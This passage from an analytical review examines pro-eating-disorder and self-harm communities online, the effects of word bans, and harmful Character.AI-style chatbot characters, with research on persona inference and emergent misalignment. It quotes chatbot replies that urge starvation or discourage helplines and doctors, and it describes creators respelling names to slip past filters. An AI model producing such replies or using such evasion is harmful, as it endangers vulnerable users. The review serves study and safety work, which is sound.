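The self-harm material on TikTok is similar. Martínez-Pastor, Blanco-Ruiz and Feijóo (2025), in *Digital mental health and hidden support*, studied 400 posts from early 2024. They took 102 from tag searches and 298 from the feed of a simulated account that behaved like an adolescent with a growing interest in the subject. None of the posts carried a warning from TikTok, and 82.2% of the titles did not mention mental illness. The researchers also found that 97.5% of the accounts were still active, and took this as a sign that they had evaded moderation. But they had excluded deleted posts and suspended accounts, so the sample could not include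 anything TikTok had already removed. The missing warnings are better evidence of a failure, because the posts were online and TikTok could have labeled them.

Some signals in short videos are images or sounds that had no particular meaning until a community adopted them. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) argues that a detector therefore has to judge text, picture and sound together, and that the detector's training data will go out of date as the references change.

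Community members must be able to recognize each other's tags and images, so a patient moderator can learn them too. Creators of chatbot characters may not need a code at all, because they write a character's hidden definition for a language model rather than for other members, and the model can follow instructions in ordinary sentences.

### Do word bans make things worse?

According to the paper's abstract, communities using variant spellings "show increased participation and support", by 15–30%, and posts with variants express more toxic, self-harming and vulnerable content. Georgia Tech's news release made a stronger claim, announcing that banning words on Instagram "makes it worse" and that the new spellings had driven up participation and support in pro-eating-disorder groups by as much as 30%.

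The 15–30% figure compares likes and comments on posts with variant tags to those on posts with the original tags, which the block had made harder to find. It doesn't measure how the block changed total engagement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 posts got 10 likes each before a block. Afterwards, 500 posts with the original tags got 6 likes each, and 300 posts with variants got 7.5 each. The variants got 25% more likes per post, but total likes fell from 10,000 to 5,250.

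Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested that the total could instead have risen because search results changed. Before the block, a search returned only the tag someone had typed, but afterwards it returned dozens of similar tags, giving people more posts to look at and like. Such a rise is plausible, but the comparison between tags cannot show that it happened.

The later analysis by Stewart and colleagues weakens the claim further. Once they controlled for members' popularity and the number of tags on each post, having a variant made no detectable difference to likes or comments. Posts with variants further from their roots got slightly more likes, but not more comments. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from popular members, or from posts with many tags, which appear in more searches.

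The finding that posts under variant spellings were more severe has a similar problem. People who learn new spellings are probably more involved than those who don't, and members who stayed longer did use more variants. If a block drives away casual visitors, the remaining posts will be more severe on average even if nobody's condition has changed. The data also fit the explanation that the block isolated people and made their condition worse.

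A block may also help people whom these studies barely observe. Gerrard thinks that restricting search protects those who are curious but not yet part of a community, since members already follow one another and don't depend on search. *I just finally wanted to belong somewhere*, an interview study of people who had posted pictures of their self-injury on Instagram, gives this some support, because many of them had followed pages with such pictures before posting their own. But everyone in the study had gone on to post, so it doesn't show how many others looked and left, or how many a block would have kept away. According to the same study, blocking tags is probably not enough, because people can create new ones and moderators then have to check the content by hand.

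*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence in favor of moderation. It compares Twitter, now X, with Reddit and TikTok, using 2.6 million tweets, nearly 400,000 Reddit posts and comments, and about 15,000 TikTok videos with their comments. Twitter moderated loosely, and a search term associated with its pro-anorexia community still worked in March 2023. Reddit had banned forums that promoted eating disorders in 2018. TikTok blocked certain searches and sent users to mental health resources.

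For Twitter, the researchers used an algorithm to divide a network of users who had retweeted one another into clusters. Four of the ten largest clusters promoted eating disorders, and a fifth criticized them. Members of the four mostly retweeted people in the same few clusters, which is why the paper calls them an echo chamber. On Reddit, by contrast, eating-disorder forums had many links to forums about fitness, dieting and mental health. On TikTok, eating-disorder tags were more often about recovery, and even some misspelled tags led to recovery videos. On Twitter and Reddit, where the researchers could compare original posts with replies, people in eating-disorder communities vented and received warm answers, so emotional support evidently did not depend on lax moderation.

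This study is also observational. The researchers searched Twitter and TikTok for the same words, some of which TikTok restricts. If a TikTok community had switched to respellings or other unfamiliar words, the sample would have missed it, and TikTok would have looked healthier than it was. The researchers also read only the text that accompanied the videos, and had no data to map TikTok's communities. Twitter's echo chamber may be partly a result of moderation elsewhere, if people who lost their forums on Reddit moved to Twitter. The researchers had no data from before the platforms adopted their policies, so they could not test this.

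Instagram and Reddit took different measures, which helps explain why the findings about them differ. In 2012, Instagram hid certain spellings from search, but most members kept their accounts, their followers and the ability to post, so they could undo most of the effect with a new spelling. Reddit removed whole forums, so members who respelled a word still had no forum to post it in.

Twitter also counts against the strong version of the backfire claim. It did not restrict the tags in 2012, it was still moderating them loosely ten years later, and a large pro-anorexia community was thriving there under plainly spelled tags. Such a community can therefore flourish without a word ban. There is good evidence that blocking a word changes how people spell it, but it is unknown whether Instagram's block increased or reduced total harm.

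*Thigh gaps and filtered snaps* warns that word bans can also silence people who are looking for help or describing how they cope. Griffiths and colleagues found that a respelled recovery tag was among the ten most used on TikTok, so people in recovery have apparently learned to expect filters too.

Chancellor proposed leaving the tags searchable and putting links to help organizations on the page a search opens. She also suggested that Instagram offer recovery-related terms in the search box instead of similar tags. Tumblr did something close to the first idea, and Gerrard found that users could scroll past its notice.

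## What happened when these communities built chatbots

By 2024, members of these communities were also making characters. The broadest survey of what they built is *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), written for Graphika, a company that maps online networks. A few months earlier, Futurism reporters posing as a 16-year-old had tested similar characters on Character.AI.

### What Graphika found

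Graphika's analysts picked five platforms with heavy traffic: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. They searched for characters active on 31 January 2025, using separate terms for each platform and type of harm.

To learn where the characters came from, the analysts used a map of X users interested in eating disorders and self-harm. They had built it by searching for key terms and using software to group the accounts they found by which accounts each one followed. They looked through these users' posts and links for discussions of how to build characters. They also collected the 20,000 most popular posts from each of eight Reddit forums between August 2024 and January 2025. But those forums serve chatbot users in general, and most discussion of eating-disorder and self-harm characters was on X and Tumblr, where people mainly discussed Character.AI.

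Graphika calls these communities early adopters of character-building tools. Some members had technical skills and posted instructions for others. Most creators on a platform like Character.AI don't need these skills. They normally just fill in the persona description, although Graphika often writes that members "trained" their characters.

A "buddy" character encourages the user and pretends to share their habits. When an analyst claimed to be fasting, one buddy replied, "omg sameee twinning!" It also offered to send harsh messages whenever the user was about to overeat. Another buddy explained a piece of community slang without extra prompting. Its creator may have put the slang in the persona description, or the model may have learned it in training, in which case a filter would have found no slang in the description.

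A "coach" character gives orders and insults the user for eating. Community members discussed coaches more than buddies. One coach on Character.AI, with over 3,000 chats, greeted an analyst by calling them useless for failing to starve. A related type of character, often a K-pop star or a thin woman, insults users on request. One of these had over 15,000 chats, although Graphika notes that community members disagree about insults over fatness.

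Other characters were role-play partners, such as a "toxic boyfriend" who urged the user not to eat as part of the romance. Some self-harm characters began by talking about their own injuries without encouraging the user to do anything, while others opened with a scene in which the character and the user both took part.

Buddies and coaches encourage the same behavior in opposite tones. A classifier trained to detect abuse might therefore catch many of the coaches but miss the buddies. The analysts also easily got general-purpose chatbots to talk like a coach, so users can have these conversations without a character platform or a persona description.

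Graphika doesn't estimate how many eating-disorder characters there were, though it estimates that no platform had more than 50 violent extremist characters. The chat counts show that people used the eating-disorder characters. If Character.AI's figures for chats and interactions measure the same thing, their counts were well above the median of 733 that Kieserman and colleagues found, but far below those of the platform's most popular characters.

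### Futurism's tests

Futurism's reporters found the characters in November 2024 with simple keyword searches. They told two of the coaches that they were 16 and gave a height and weight at the low end of the healthy range.

One of these, "Ana", had a public profile describing it as "determined" and "anorexic". In its greeting, it said it would take charge of the user's meals and exercise, and demanded obedience. It told the supposed teenager that a healthy body mass index was too high, and in another chat it suggested eating alone, away from the family.

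The other coach, whose name was a respelling of "Ana Coach", had over 13,900 chats. Its profile called it a "weight loss coach dedicated to helping people achieve their ideal body shape". When the reporters gave a dangerously low target weight, the character told them they were on the "right path". It then recommended long daily workouts and far too little food for a teenager.

"Streamer bf comfort" was a virtual boyfriend with over 2,600 chats. Its profile advertised "comfort and support, especially for those struggling with eating disorders". When the reporters mentioned calling a helpline, the chatbot told them not to and insisted that only it could help. When they asked whether to see a doctor, it answered, "Doctors don't know anything about eating disorders".

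Kendrin Sonneville, a University of Michigan professor who studies eating disorder prevention, read the transcripts and called them "disturbing". Sonneville said that people who look for such characters are probably already at high risk. Older forms of pro-eating-disorder material are known to increase disordered eating, but Sonneville cautioned that researchers had not yet studied the chatbot version well. A chatbot could plausibly have a stronger effect because it tailors a continuing conversation to the user.

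Character.AI replied through a crisis public relations firm. It mentioned its blocklists and promised to remove any of the reported characters that broke its terms and to show users under 18 less sensitive content. It also pointed to a disclaimer in every chat that told users to treat what characters say as fiction. The company removed both coaches and some other characters but left others online, including one that greeted users with a promise to help them become "SKINNY". In its statement, the company did not explain how any of the characters had passed its checks.

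### Why the filters failed

The three characters show three different ways for a filter to fail.

| Character | Public text | Behavior in the test | Likely reason it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | "Anorexic"; offers to control the user's diet | Called a healthy body mass index too high | The company did not enforce its rule |
| Respelled "Ana Coach" | Coach for an "ideal body shape" | Approved of a dangerously low target weight | The disguised name matched nothing on a list |
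| Streamer bf comfort | Support for people with eating disorders | Discouraged the user from calling a helpline or seeing a doctor | The text broke no rule |

"Ana" was an enforcement failure. The greeting made the character's purpose unmistakable, and the company's staff could have found the character with the same keyword search the reporters used. But blocking the name would have affected every character with that ordinary first name, and a character with anorexia could belong in a serious story.

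Character.AI had similar failures with suicide-themed chatbots. *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* (Harrison Dupré), published shortly before the eating-disorder tests, describes a character whose profile advertised a "dream of a shared suicide". That character and the others in the article were still online when Futurism published it. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), written after the bankruptcy filing, calls the company's approach "deeply reactive".

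Lack of staff may explain some of this. Daniel Siegel, an analyst at Graphika, said in CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* that many platforms are small startups still working out how to handle abuse. Character.AI had 16 moderators in September 2025, 11 of them contractors, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. In 2024 the company had reported more than 100,000 new characters a day. Even at 100,000 a day, 16 people working eight-hour shifts would have less than five seconds for each character, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

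The coach's respelled name resembles the altered hashtags on Instagram. Graphika also saw creators respell characters' names, "almost certainly" to avoid filters on particular words. Ordinary text normalization would probably have recovered this name. But the respelling may have made little difference, because the rest of the profile was an unremarkable advertisement for a weight-loss coach. If the character had been named "Weight Loss Coach", its profile would have contained no coded words. The best remaining clue would have been its greeting, "I am here to make you skinny", which a platform that allows weight-loss coaches might well accept.

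The comforting boyfriend is the most important case for judging persona filters, because a better reading of its public profile would not have stopped it. A blocklist containing "eating disorders" would have caught the profile, but also every character that really does comfort people with eating disorders or send them to a doctor. The objectionable text was the character's answer to a question about doctors, which was generated only after someone asked.

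Such characters can also mislead users, which the coaches usually don't. Someone who opens a chat with a comforting boyfriend may be looking for help, and may even be ready to call a helpline, whereas someone who chooses "Ana" probably knows what to expect. Possessive boyfriends are common in role-played romance, and a line that suits the genre becomes dangerous when the user is really ill. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told CyberScoop that teenagers with these disorders are especially vulnerable to chatbots because they seek validation.

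Both investigations probably missed many harmful characters with harmless descriptions. A keyword search returns only characters whose public text contains the keyword, so it works well for finding open violations and known respellings. Futurism could find the boyfriend because its profile mentioned eating disorders. A search for eating-disorder terms would not have found a character described as an ordinary strict coach or romantic partner, however it behaved in conversation. We therefore can't work out from these investigations what proportion of harmful characters have harmless descriptions, but it is probably larger than they suggest.

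### What the public profile may hide

A persona description can be harmful even when its profile is harmless. One of the suicide-themed characters, "ANGST Scaramouche", had 1.5 million chats. Its profile described empathetic support for people with suicidal thoughts, but its greeting was a scene in which the user was on the verge of suicide. A filter would have missed this obvious violation unless it checked the greeting as well as the profile.

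The boyfriend chatbot's definition could likewise have included an instruction to keep users away from doctors. Futurism quotes the profile and the conversation, but not the definition. If the instruction was there, the chatbot was an enforcement failure like "Ana", though the public may not have been able to see the field that contained it.

"Angel to Dead" is a slightly stronger example of an innocent description. Its profile called it a "beacon of hope" and suggested that users ask it what resources were available. When Harrison Dupré asked for a suicide hotline, the character replied, "You have me, why do you need other humans". A creator who wanted to keep users from outside help would be unlikely to suggest asking about resources. This is only weak evidence, since this character's definition is also unknown.

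### Later investigations

Tests of other chatbots provide better evidence, because their results are hard to attribute to a harmful definition. For *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), testers talked to five of the most-used generic therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. The characters at first discouraged harmful steps such as abruptly stopping medication. Later, two of them supported the user in coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and wrote personal plans for doing so. One of the two urged the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's.

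The persona description presumably stayed the same throughout each conversation, so it cannot by itself explain why the advice changed. A platform could still prevent some of these conversations by banning characters that present themselves as therapists, but this would also remove any that kept giving sensible advice. Character.AI already prohibited characters that give medical advice, and Hengesbach and Winters want it to enforce that rule.

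Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika, where the company rather than a stranger designs the companion. They set Replika to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend and had Gemini 2.5 Flash play nine vulnerable users, including people with eating disorders, using descriptions that a clinical psychologist had selected. After small talk, each simulated user raised a series of risky topics. A language model labeled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. In a scenario about behaviors that people with eating disorders use to compensate for eating, it labeled 62.5% of replies as harmful.

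The second figure probably rests on a few dozen replies at most, because the researchers limited each scenario to 15 turns. Neither figure estimates how often real users receive harmful replies, since the researchers chose dangerous subjects for the conversations. But Juneja and Lomidze attribute the harmful replies to behavior much like the buddies'. Replika tended to mirror what users told it and respond with curiosity and care, and it almost never expressed disapproval. A supportive companion can therefore reinforce disordered eating even when nobody designed it to.

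Chatbots based on ordinary fictional characters can also give harmful replies. Adult researchers from ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group, spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters on Character.AI using accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful replies: 296 were sexual, 173 involved emotional manipulation, 98 violence or self-harm, 58 mental health risks, and 44 racism or hate speech. A character based on Rey from *Star Wars* helped a supposed 13-year-old hide from her parents that she had stopped taking antidepressants. An Eeyore character told another that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to make fun of her.

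A filter would be unlikely to block a persona description that calls Eeyore pessimistic. However, the group's categories are broad, and it counts characters claiming to be human as emotional manipulation. The group also reports harmful replies per hour rather than as a share of all replies, so its total can't be compared with the Replika figures.

Some allegations concern real users. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 and filed an unredacted complaint in October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several conversations that the state dates to 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and advised them to starve. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. If the dates are right, such conversations continued after the company promised improvements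 in late 2024. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Without the persona descriptions, nobody can tell what kind of failure occurred.

User reports provide another partial count. Character.AI told eSafety that between July and September 2025 it had confirmed 642 reports worldwide about self-harm material, a category that includes promotion of eating disorders. This count leaves out material that users didn't report, and it could rise because of easier reporting or more harm.

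Nobody appears to have published a systematic repeat of Futurism's eating-disorder tests. The closest attempt is in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, where Oberoi (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the behavior described in Kentucky's complaint. Oberoi made one informal attempt and didn't state the number of characters or conversations, so the result is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

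Repeating the original test would now be difficult because Character.AI no longer allows a declared 16-year-old to have an open-ended chat. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If the court approves the sale after hearings on 7 and 8 December, the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer to the buyer, but adult users will keep their characters, which could include harmful ones that the company has never removed.

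## How a description and a conversation together produce behavior

A character's advice can change during a chat, as the therapist characters' advice on antidepressants did, because the model continues the whole prompt, which includes the conversation so far as well as the persona description. Most descriptions also leave much of the character's behavior unspecified.

The description of Mira, the strict coach, gives no age, no sport and no opinion on skipping meals. When a user brings up food, the model still has to write Mira's answer. Its training text contains many coaches, from novels, forums and film scripts, and traits that appear together in that text tend to appear together in what the model writes.

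### The inference formula

Call the description D and the chat so far C, including the user's latest message. Let z stand for one of the characters the model could be playing. The probability of a reply is then

p(reply | D, C) = Σ_z p(reply | z, C) p(z | D, C).

The factor p(z | D, C) is the weight of one possible character, given everything in the prompt. The factor p(reply | z, C) is the probability that this character would give the reply at this point in the chat. The sum runs over all the possible characters. As the chat grows, Bayes' rule updates the weights:

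p(z | D, C) ∝ p(z | D) p(C | z, D).

A possible character gains weight when the chat is more likely with that character than with the others.

*PICLe* (2024) already treated a model's output as a weighted mixture of personas. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the same kind of formula for "latent concepts", with personas as their main test. The formula describes a model's output and doesn't imply that the software keeps a list of candidates and multiplies probabilities. It also assumes, for simplicity, that the description affects the reply only through z.

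A persona filter runs before there is any chat, so even a perfect one could estimate only p(z | D).

### The strict coach in numbers

Suppose the model could read "strict coach" in three ways. A user then writes that they ate too much today and asks Mira to be hard on them about it.

| Possible character | Weight from the description | Weight after the message | Share of replies that are harmful |
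|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic trainer | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Harsh dieter | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Promoter of an eating disorder | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Before the message, the risk that a reply is harmful is 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.134, or about 13%. After the message, with the same description, it is 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.396, or about 40%.

The new weights depend on how well the message fits each character. They are correct if such a message is 14 times as likely in a chat with a disorder promoter as in a chat with a trainer, and 3.7 times as likely with a harsh dieter as with a trainer. The promoter started with one-fourteenth of the trainer's weight, so one such message makes the two equally likely.

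Mira's own reply then becomes part of the chat and changes the weights again. If the reply is harmful, the promoter's weight rises to 0.68 and the risk for the next reply rises to 70%. If it is harmless, the risk falls to 19%. Two users could therefore open the same character, send the same first message and face very different risks one reply later. The average risk across such chats stays at about 40%, because 0.396 × 70% + 0.604 × 19% is about 40%. In this idealized model, Mira's replies make the risk vary between chats, but any general trend toward or away from harm has to come from what users write.

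The example keeps each character's harm rate fixed, which is unrealistic. Even the athletic trainer might give worse answers to a user who has stopped eating than to one who has missed a training session. So a chat can raise the risk by changing which character the model plays or by putting the same character in a situation it handles badly.

### Evidence that models infer characters

Bigelow and colleagues tested the updating step on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked it whether it would make certain statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath or a narcissist. Before each question, they placed up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as that persona would. With more exchanges, the probability of an in-persona answer rose slowly, then steeply, then leveled off. Across five personas, the fitted formula's predictions had an average correlation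 of 0.98 with the held-out results.

The sudden rise follows from the mathematics. For one persona against all alternatives, the logarithm of the odds is a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

Evidence adds to this sum, but equal additions don't raise the probability equally. Going from −4 to −2 raises the probability from about 2% to 12%, while going from −1 to +1 raises it from 27% to 73%. A conversation can therefore look harmless for a long time and then become harmful within a few messages. The experiment used yes-or-no questions, and the researchers wrote the assistant's earlier answers, which users of a character platform usually can't do. Real chats probably contain weaker and more mixed evidence.

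Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the weights inside models. They trained small models on artificial sequences, such as rolls of dice with different biases, where the correct probabilities are known. Each model's internal state was close to a weighted mixture of one pattern per die, and the weights matched the probabilities from Bayes' rule. When a full-sized language model was given the persona test from Bigelow and colleagues, its internal weights also followed the accumulating evidence. But the small models could sometimes handle dice they had never seen, using a separate part of their internal state. Similarly, a model may put together a character that matches nothing in its training, so the formula's list of possible characters is a simplification.

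*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured a model's surprise at a text, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to each successive word or word piece. For text written in character, surprise was high at first without a persona prompt and fell over a few dozen word pieces, but was low from the start with the right persona prompt. This would be expected if the model without the prompt was inferring who was speaking, although the paper calls that interpretation speculative.

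A third kind of evidence comes from comparing the characters a model can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, such as jester, oracle and consultant, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, to get a vector for each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors. A cue that moves a model along one of these dimensions should therefore change many traits at once, which would explain how a one-line description produces a full personality.

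The main dimension measured how close a role was to the model's default, the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. Consultants and reviewers were near the default, while ghosts, bards and tricksters were far from it. The researchers also examined a version of one model, Gemma 2, without the assistant training. Its dimensions were nearly the same, so the model had apparently learned them from ordinary text.

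Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can also bring out a whole character. Models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior sometimes behave badly in unrelated areas too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) linked this to an internal signal it named the "toxic persona". In the training text, the signal was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. The original model gave misaligned answers when the researchers strengthened this signal.

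In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar signals in four open models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened signals for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for the assistant's identity. By adjusting one signal at a time, they could cause as many as 62% of a normal model's answers to be misaligned, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these signals and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

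A persona description doesn't change a model's training, so the fine-tuning results are only indirect evidence about character platforms. But they show that models associate many kinds of bad behavior with one another, as parts of a recognizable type of person. A creator or user who introduces one kind may get some of the others.

### Villains that come out too mild

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that models played villains less faithfully than moral characters, which suggests that descriptions alone do not determine behavior. They used 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. They gave each model a character profile and a scene, and told it to perform as an expert actor. A second model deducted points wherever the performance contradicted the profile. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good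 characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

The largest drop came between flawed characters and egoists, so models already had trouble with ordinary selfishness. They also tended to replace manipulation with crude aggression. In one scene, two scheming rulers should have tried to outwit each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats. A model's general quality poorly predicted how well it played villains. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but only tenth on a popular leaderboard for general conversation.

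To address the possibility that villains are simply harder to write, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 211 profiles of similar length and detail in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. All five of their models played immoral characters less faithfully than moral ones. When they rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones but kept the personal details, scores on a test with several characters fell by about 20 points. Rewriting immoral profiles as moral ones raised scores by only 2 to 3 points.

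Jun and colleagues also compared one model, OLMo 3.1, before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favor the answers that people or other models prefer. The gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. Faithfulness to immoral profiles fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while faithfulness to moral ones rose slightly. The training evidently caused part of the problem, but a gap existed before it.

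Safety training could reduce the formula's weight on truly villainous characters, so that the model reads "cruel king" as a bad-tempered king. Or it could lead the model to settle on the right character but avoid the replies that character would give. Either effect would produce a mild villain, and the scores don't show which one occurred. Models kept surface traits such as extraversion fairly well and did worst on a character's goals and morality, which suggests that they often reproduce a villain's manner without the motive.

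Jun and colleagues report safety classifier results for two models, in which the classifier flagged only 0.2% to 0.3% of the immoral characters' lines. A filter that blocked these profiles would mostly have blocked harmless fiction. However, the characters were talking to each other in invented scenes, not to users asking for help or approval. The classifier also judged each line separately, so it could have missed manipulation that builds up over a conversation.

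This mildness offers little protection against the characters that journalists and analysts found in 2024 and 2025. The role of an insulting diet coach requires roughly the crude aggression that models can produce. The "buddy" characters and the comforting boyfriend were warm and encouraging, as developers train models to be, rather than villainous.

### A supportive companion and a user at risk

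The Replika simulation by Juneja and Lomidze shows how such warmth can go wrong. Each simulated user had 40 friendly exchanges with Replika before the risky topics began, because companion apps may treat new accounts differently. Four of the nine risky scenarios matched the user's condition, and the other five were the same for everyone, with topics such as infidelity and sharing bank details.

The overall rate of harmful replies, 15.2%, hides large differences between subjects.

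| Simulated user | Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | Compensating for eating | 62.5% |
| Eating disorder | Social judgment | 62.5% |
| Eating disorder | Promising to restrict food | 56.2% |
| Eating disorder | Secrecy | 43.8% |
| Depression | Withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Depression | Self-harm as a way of coping | 6.2% |
| Depression | Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
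| Anxiety | All four anxiety scenarios | 0% |

The rates for eating disorders are consistent with 32 replies each, so 62.5% would be 20 harmful replies. Even in a sample this small, the difference between 20 and none is too large to plausibly be chance. Replika seems to have responded to talk of suicide as a warning sign but to food restriction as an achievement. When one user felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, it answered, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what."

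GPT-5 sorted the replies by type and labeled 90.9% as supportive or mirroring, meaning they reassured the user or echoed the user's message. Only 1.4% refused something or set a limit. Supportive replies to neutral or constructive messages were usually harmless. When a user announced or asked for help with something dangerous, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful.

These results don't require any change of character. A loving partner who supports whatever the user wants can remain the same while the user's plans become more dangerous. In the formula, the weights p(z | D, C) stay the same, and p(reply | z, C) changes because C has changed. A check that looked only for a change of character would miss this kind of harm.

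Juneja and Lomidze repeated the experiment on Character.AI. They avoided characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend" and chose two popular ones they considered neutral, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". Of 1,586 replies, 35.7% were harmful, more than twice Replika's rate. This is some of the best evidence that characters with unremarkable public profiles can produce harmful conversations, although the two characters' hidden definitions could have been worse than their public profiles.

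The overall rates are rough. GPT-5's safety labels agreed with human ones on 86.8% of a sample of 250 Replika replies, and the roughly 13% disagreement is large when only 15.2% of all replies were labeled harmful. The simulated users were also unusually persistent, whereas a real person might change the subject, calm down or close the app. A second program checked every message the simulated users wrote and had about a quarter of them rewritten because they strayed from the scenario or the user's personality.

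### Two weeks with real users

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 102 adults in Australia who already used role-play companions. The researchers couldn't record chats on Character.AI, so they built a similar platform. They took 500 of Character.AI's most popular characters, using GPT-5 to write fuller backstories for them and GPT-4.1 to play them. Participants chatted for about ten minutes a day for a week, then stopped for a week. This produced 17,305 exchanges, each a user's message and the character's reply. OpenAI's moderation tool screened the exchanges, and two of the researchers checked those it flagged.

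Over the week, the share flagged for harassment fell from about 8.0% to 3.8%, and the share flagged for violence fell from 11.6% to 8.8%. Self-harm, hate and sexual content each stayed below 0.5% every day. So these conversations became milder on average, unlike the ones Juneja and Lomidze steered toward danger.

A flag was often a poor sign of harm. One exchange flagged as harassment described rich people as "fat cats", and much of the violence was fantasy combat with game and anime characters. The characters usually went along with violence and insults but turned down explicit sex and hate speech while staying in character. Since the tool checked the user's message and the reply together, the figures don't show whether the decline came from the characters or from users who had tired of fighting.

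Unexpectedly, participants with little depression, loneliness or anxiety had 24% of their exchanges flagged, compared with 6% to 11% in the three more distressed groups, perhaps because the healthier group played more battle scenes. Self-harm flags were slightly more common among the most distressed participants (0.6% of exchanges, or 26) than in the healthier group (0.4%, or 36), but both counts are small. A platform that counted all flags equally would have focused on the healthier group, who probably needed the least attention.

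Deng and colleagues also looked at when flags appeared within a day's conversation. On average, the first came 13% to 46% of the way through and the last 51% to 93%, depending on the group and the day. They interpret this as risk that emerges after a relationship has built up. But the figures don't show that characters became riskier as a conversation went on, because flags scattered at random would look much the same. With three random flags in a conversation, the first would fall on average at 25% and the last at 75%.

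Mood generally improved during a session, and depression scores fell over the week of use in the two groups with the highest initial scores. The paper reports that scores in one of these groups, which had ten people, rose significantly again after the chats ended, but the test statistic of 1.05 would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.29, not the reported 0.040. The study had no comparison group without a companion, so the improvements may also have had other causes. It excluded people with serious mental health conditions and didn't measure eating disorders, so it is a better guide to ordinary use than to the conversations that worry eating disorder specialists.

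### Long chats that wear a character away

*Persistent Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of drift toward safety. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life and opinions, and others were everyday requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and inserted test questions, so they could ask a character the same question at the start, in the middle and at the end.

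At the start of a conversation, models playing a character answered more unsafe questions than the same models with no character. As the conversation went on, they refused more of these questions, until they behaved almost like the default assistant. Before any conversation, for instance, Gemma 3 playing Lestat gave a detailed answer to a question about hurting someone, but after 102 rounds of interview it flatly refused.

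The characters lost their personalities as well as their willingness to answer. Their knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and their scores on a personality test moved toward the default assistant's. This happened faster when users asked for help with tasks than when they asked about the character. Larger models stayed in character better, but they drifted too. The loss was only partly an improvement in safety, because after long interviews the characters also refused more harmless questions. Gemma helped stage a massacre for a television show at the start but refused to do so after a long interview.

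Even the longest conversation fit in each model's context window, so the description was still in the prompt at the end. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing chat dilutes the description's influence. If so, the effect may be weaker on platforms with small context windows. When the software drops old messages and keeps the persona text, as on Chai, the description's share of the prompt stops falling once the window is full. More than 99.99% of the chats in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, are shorter than these test conversations, so few users would chat long enough to see the full effect.

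### Why drift runs both ways

The formula can account for both directions if the default assistant is one of the possible characters. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that Mira starts with a 2% chance of really being the default assistant. A user then asks for recipes and travel tips, and every exchange is 5% more likely with the assistant than with a coach. After 100 exchanges, the odds that she is the assistant have grown by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, which raises the chance to 73%. A character can therefore fade without any single exchange looking important. Real models would probably change more slowly, because Bigelow and colleagues found that each additional example counts for less than the one before.

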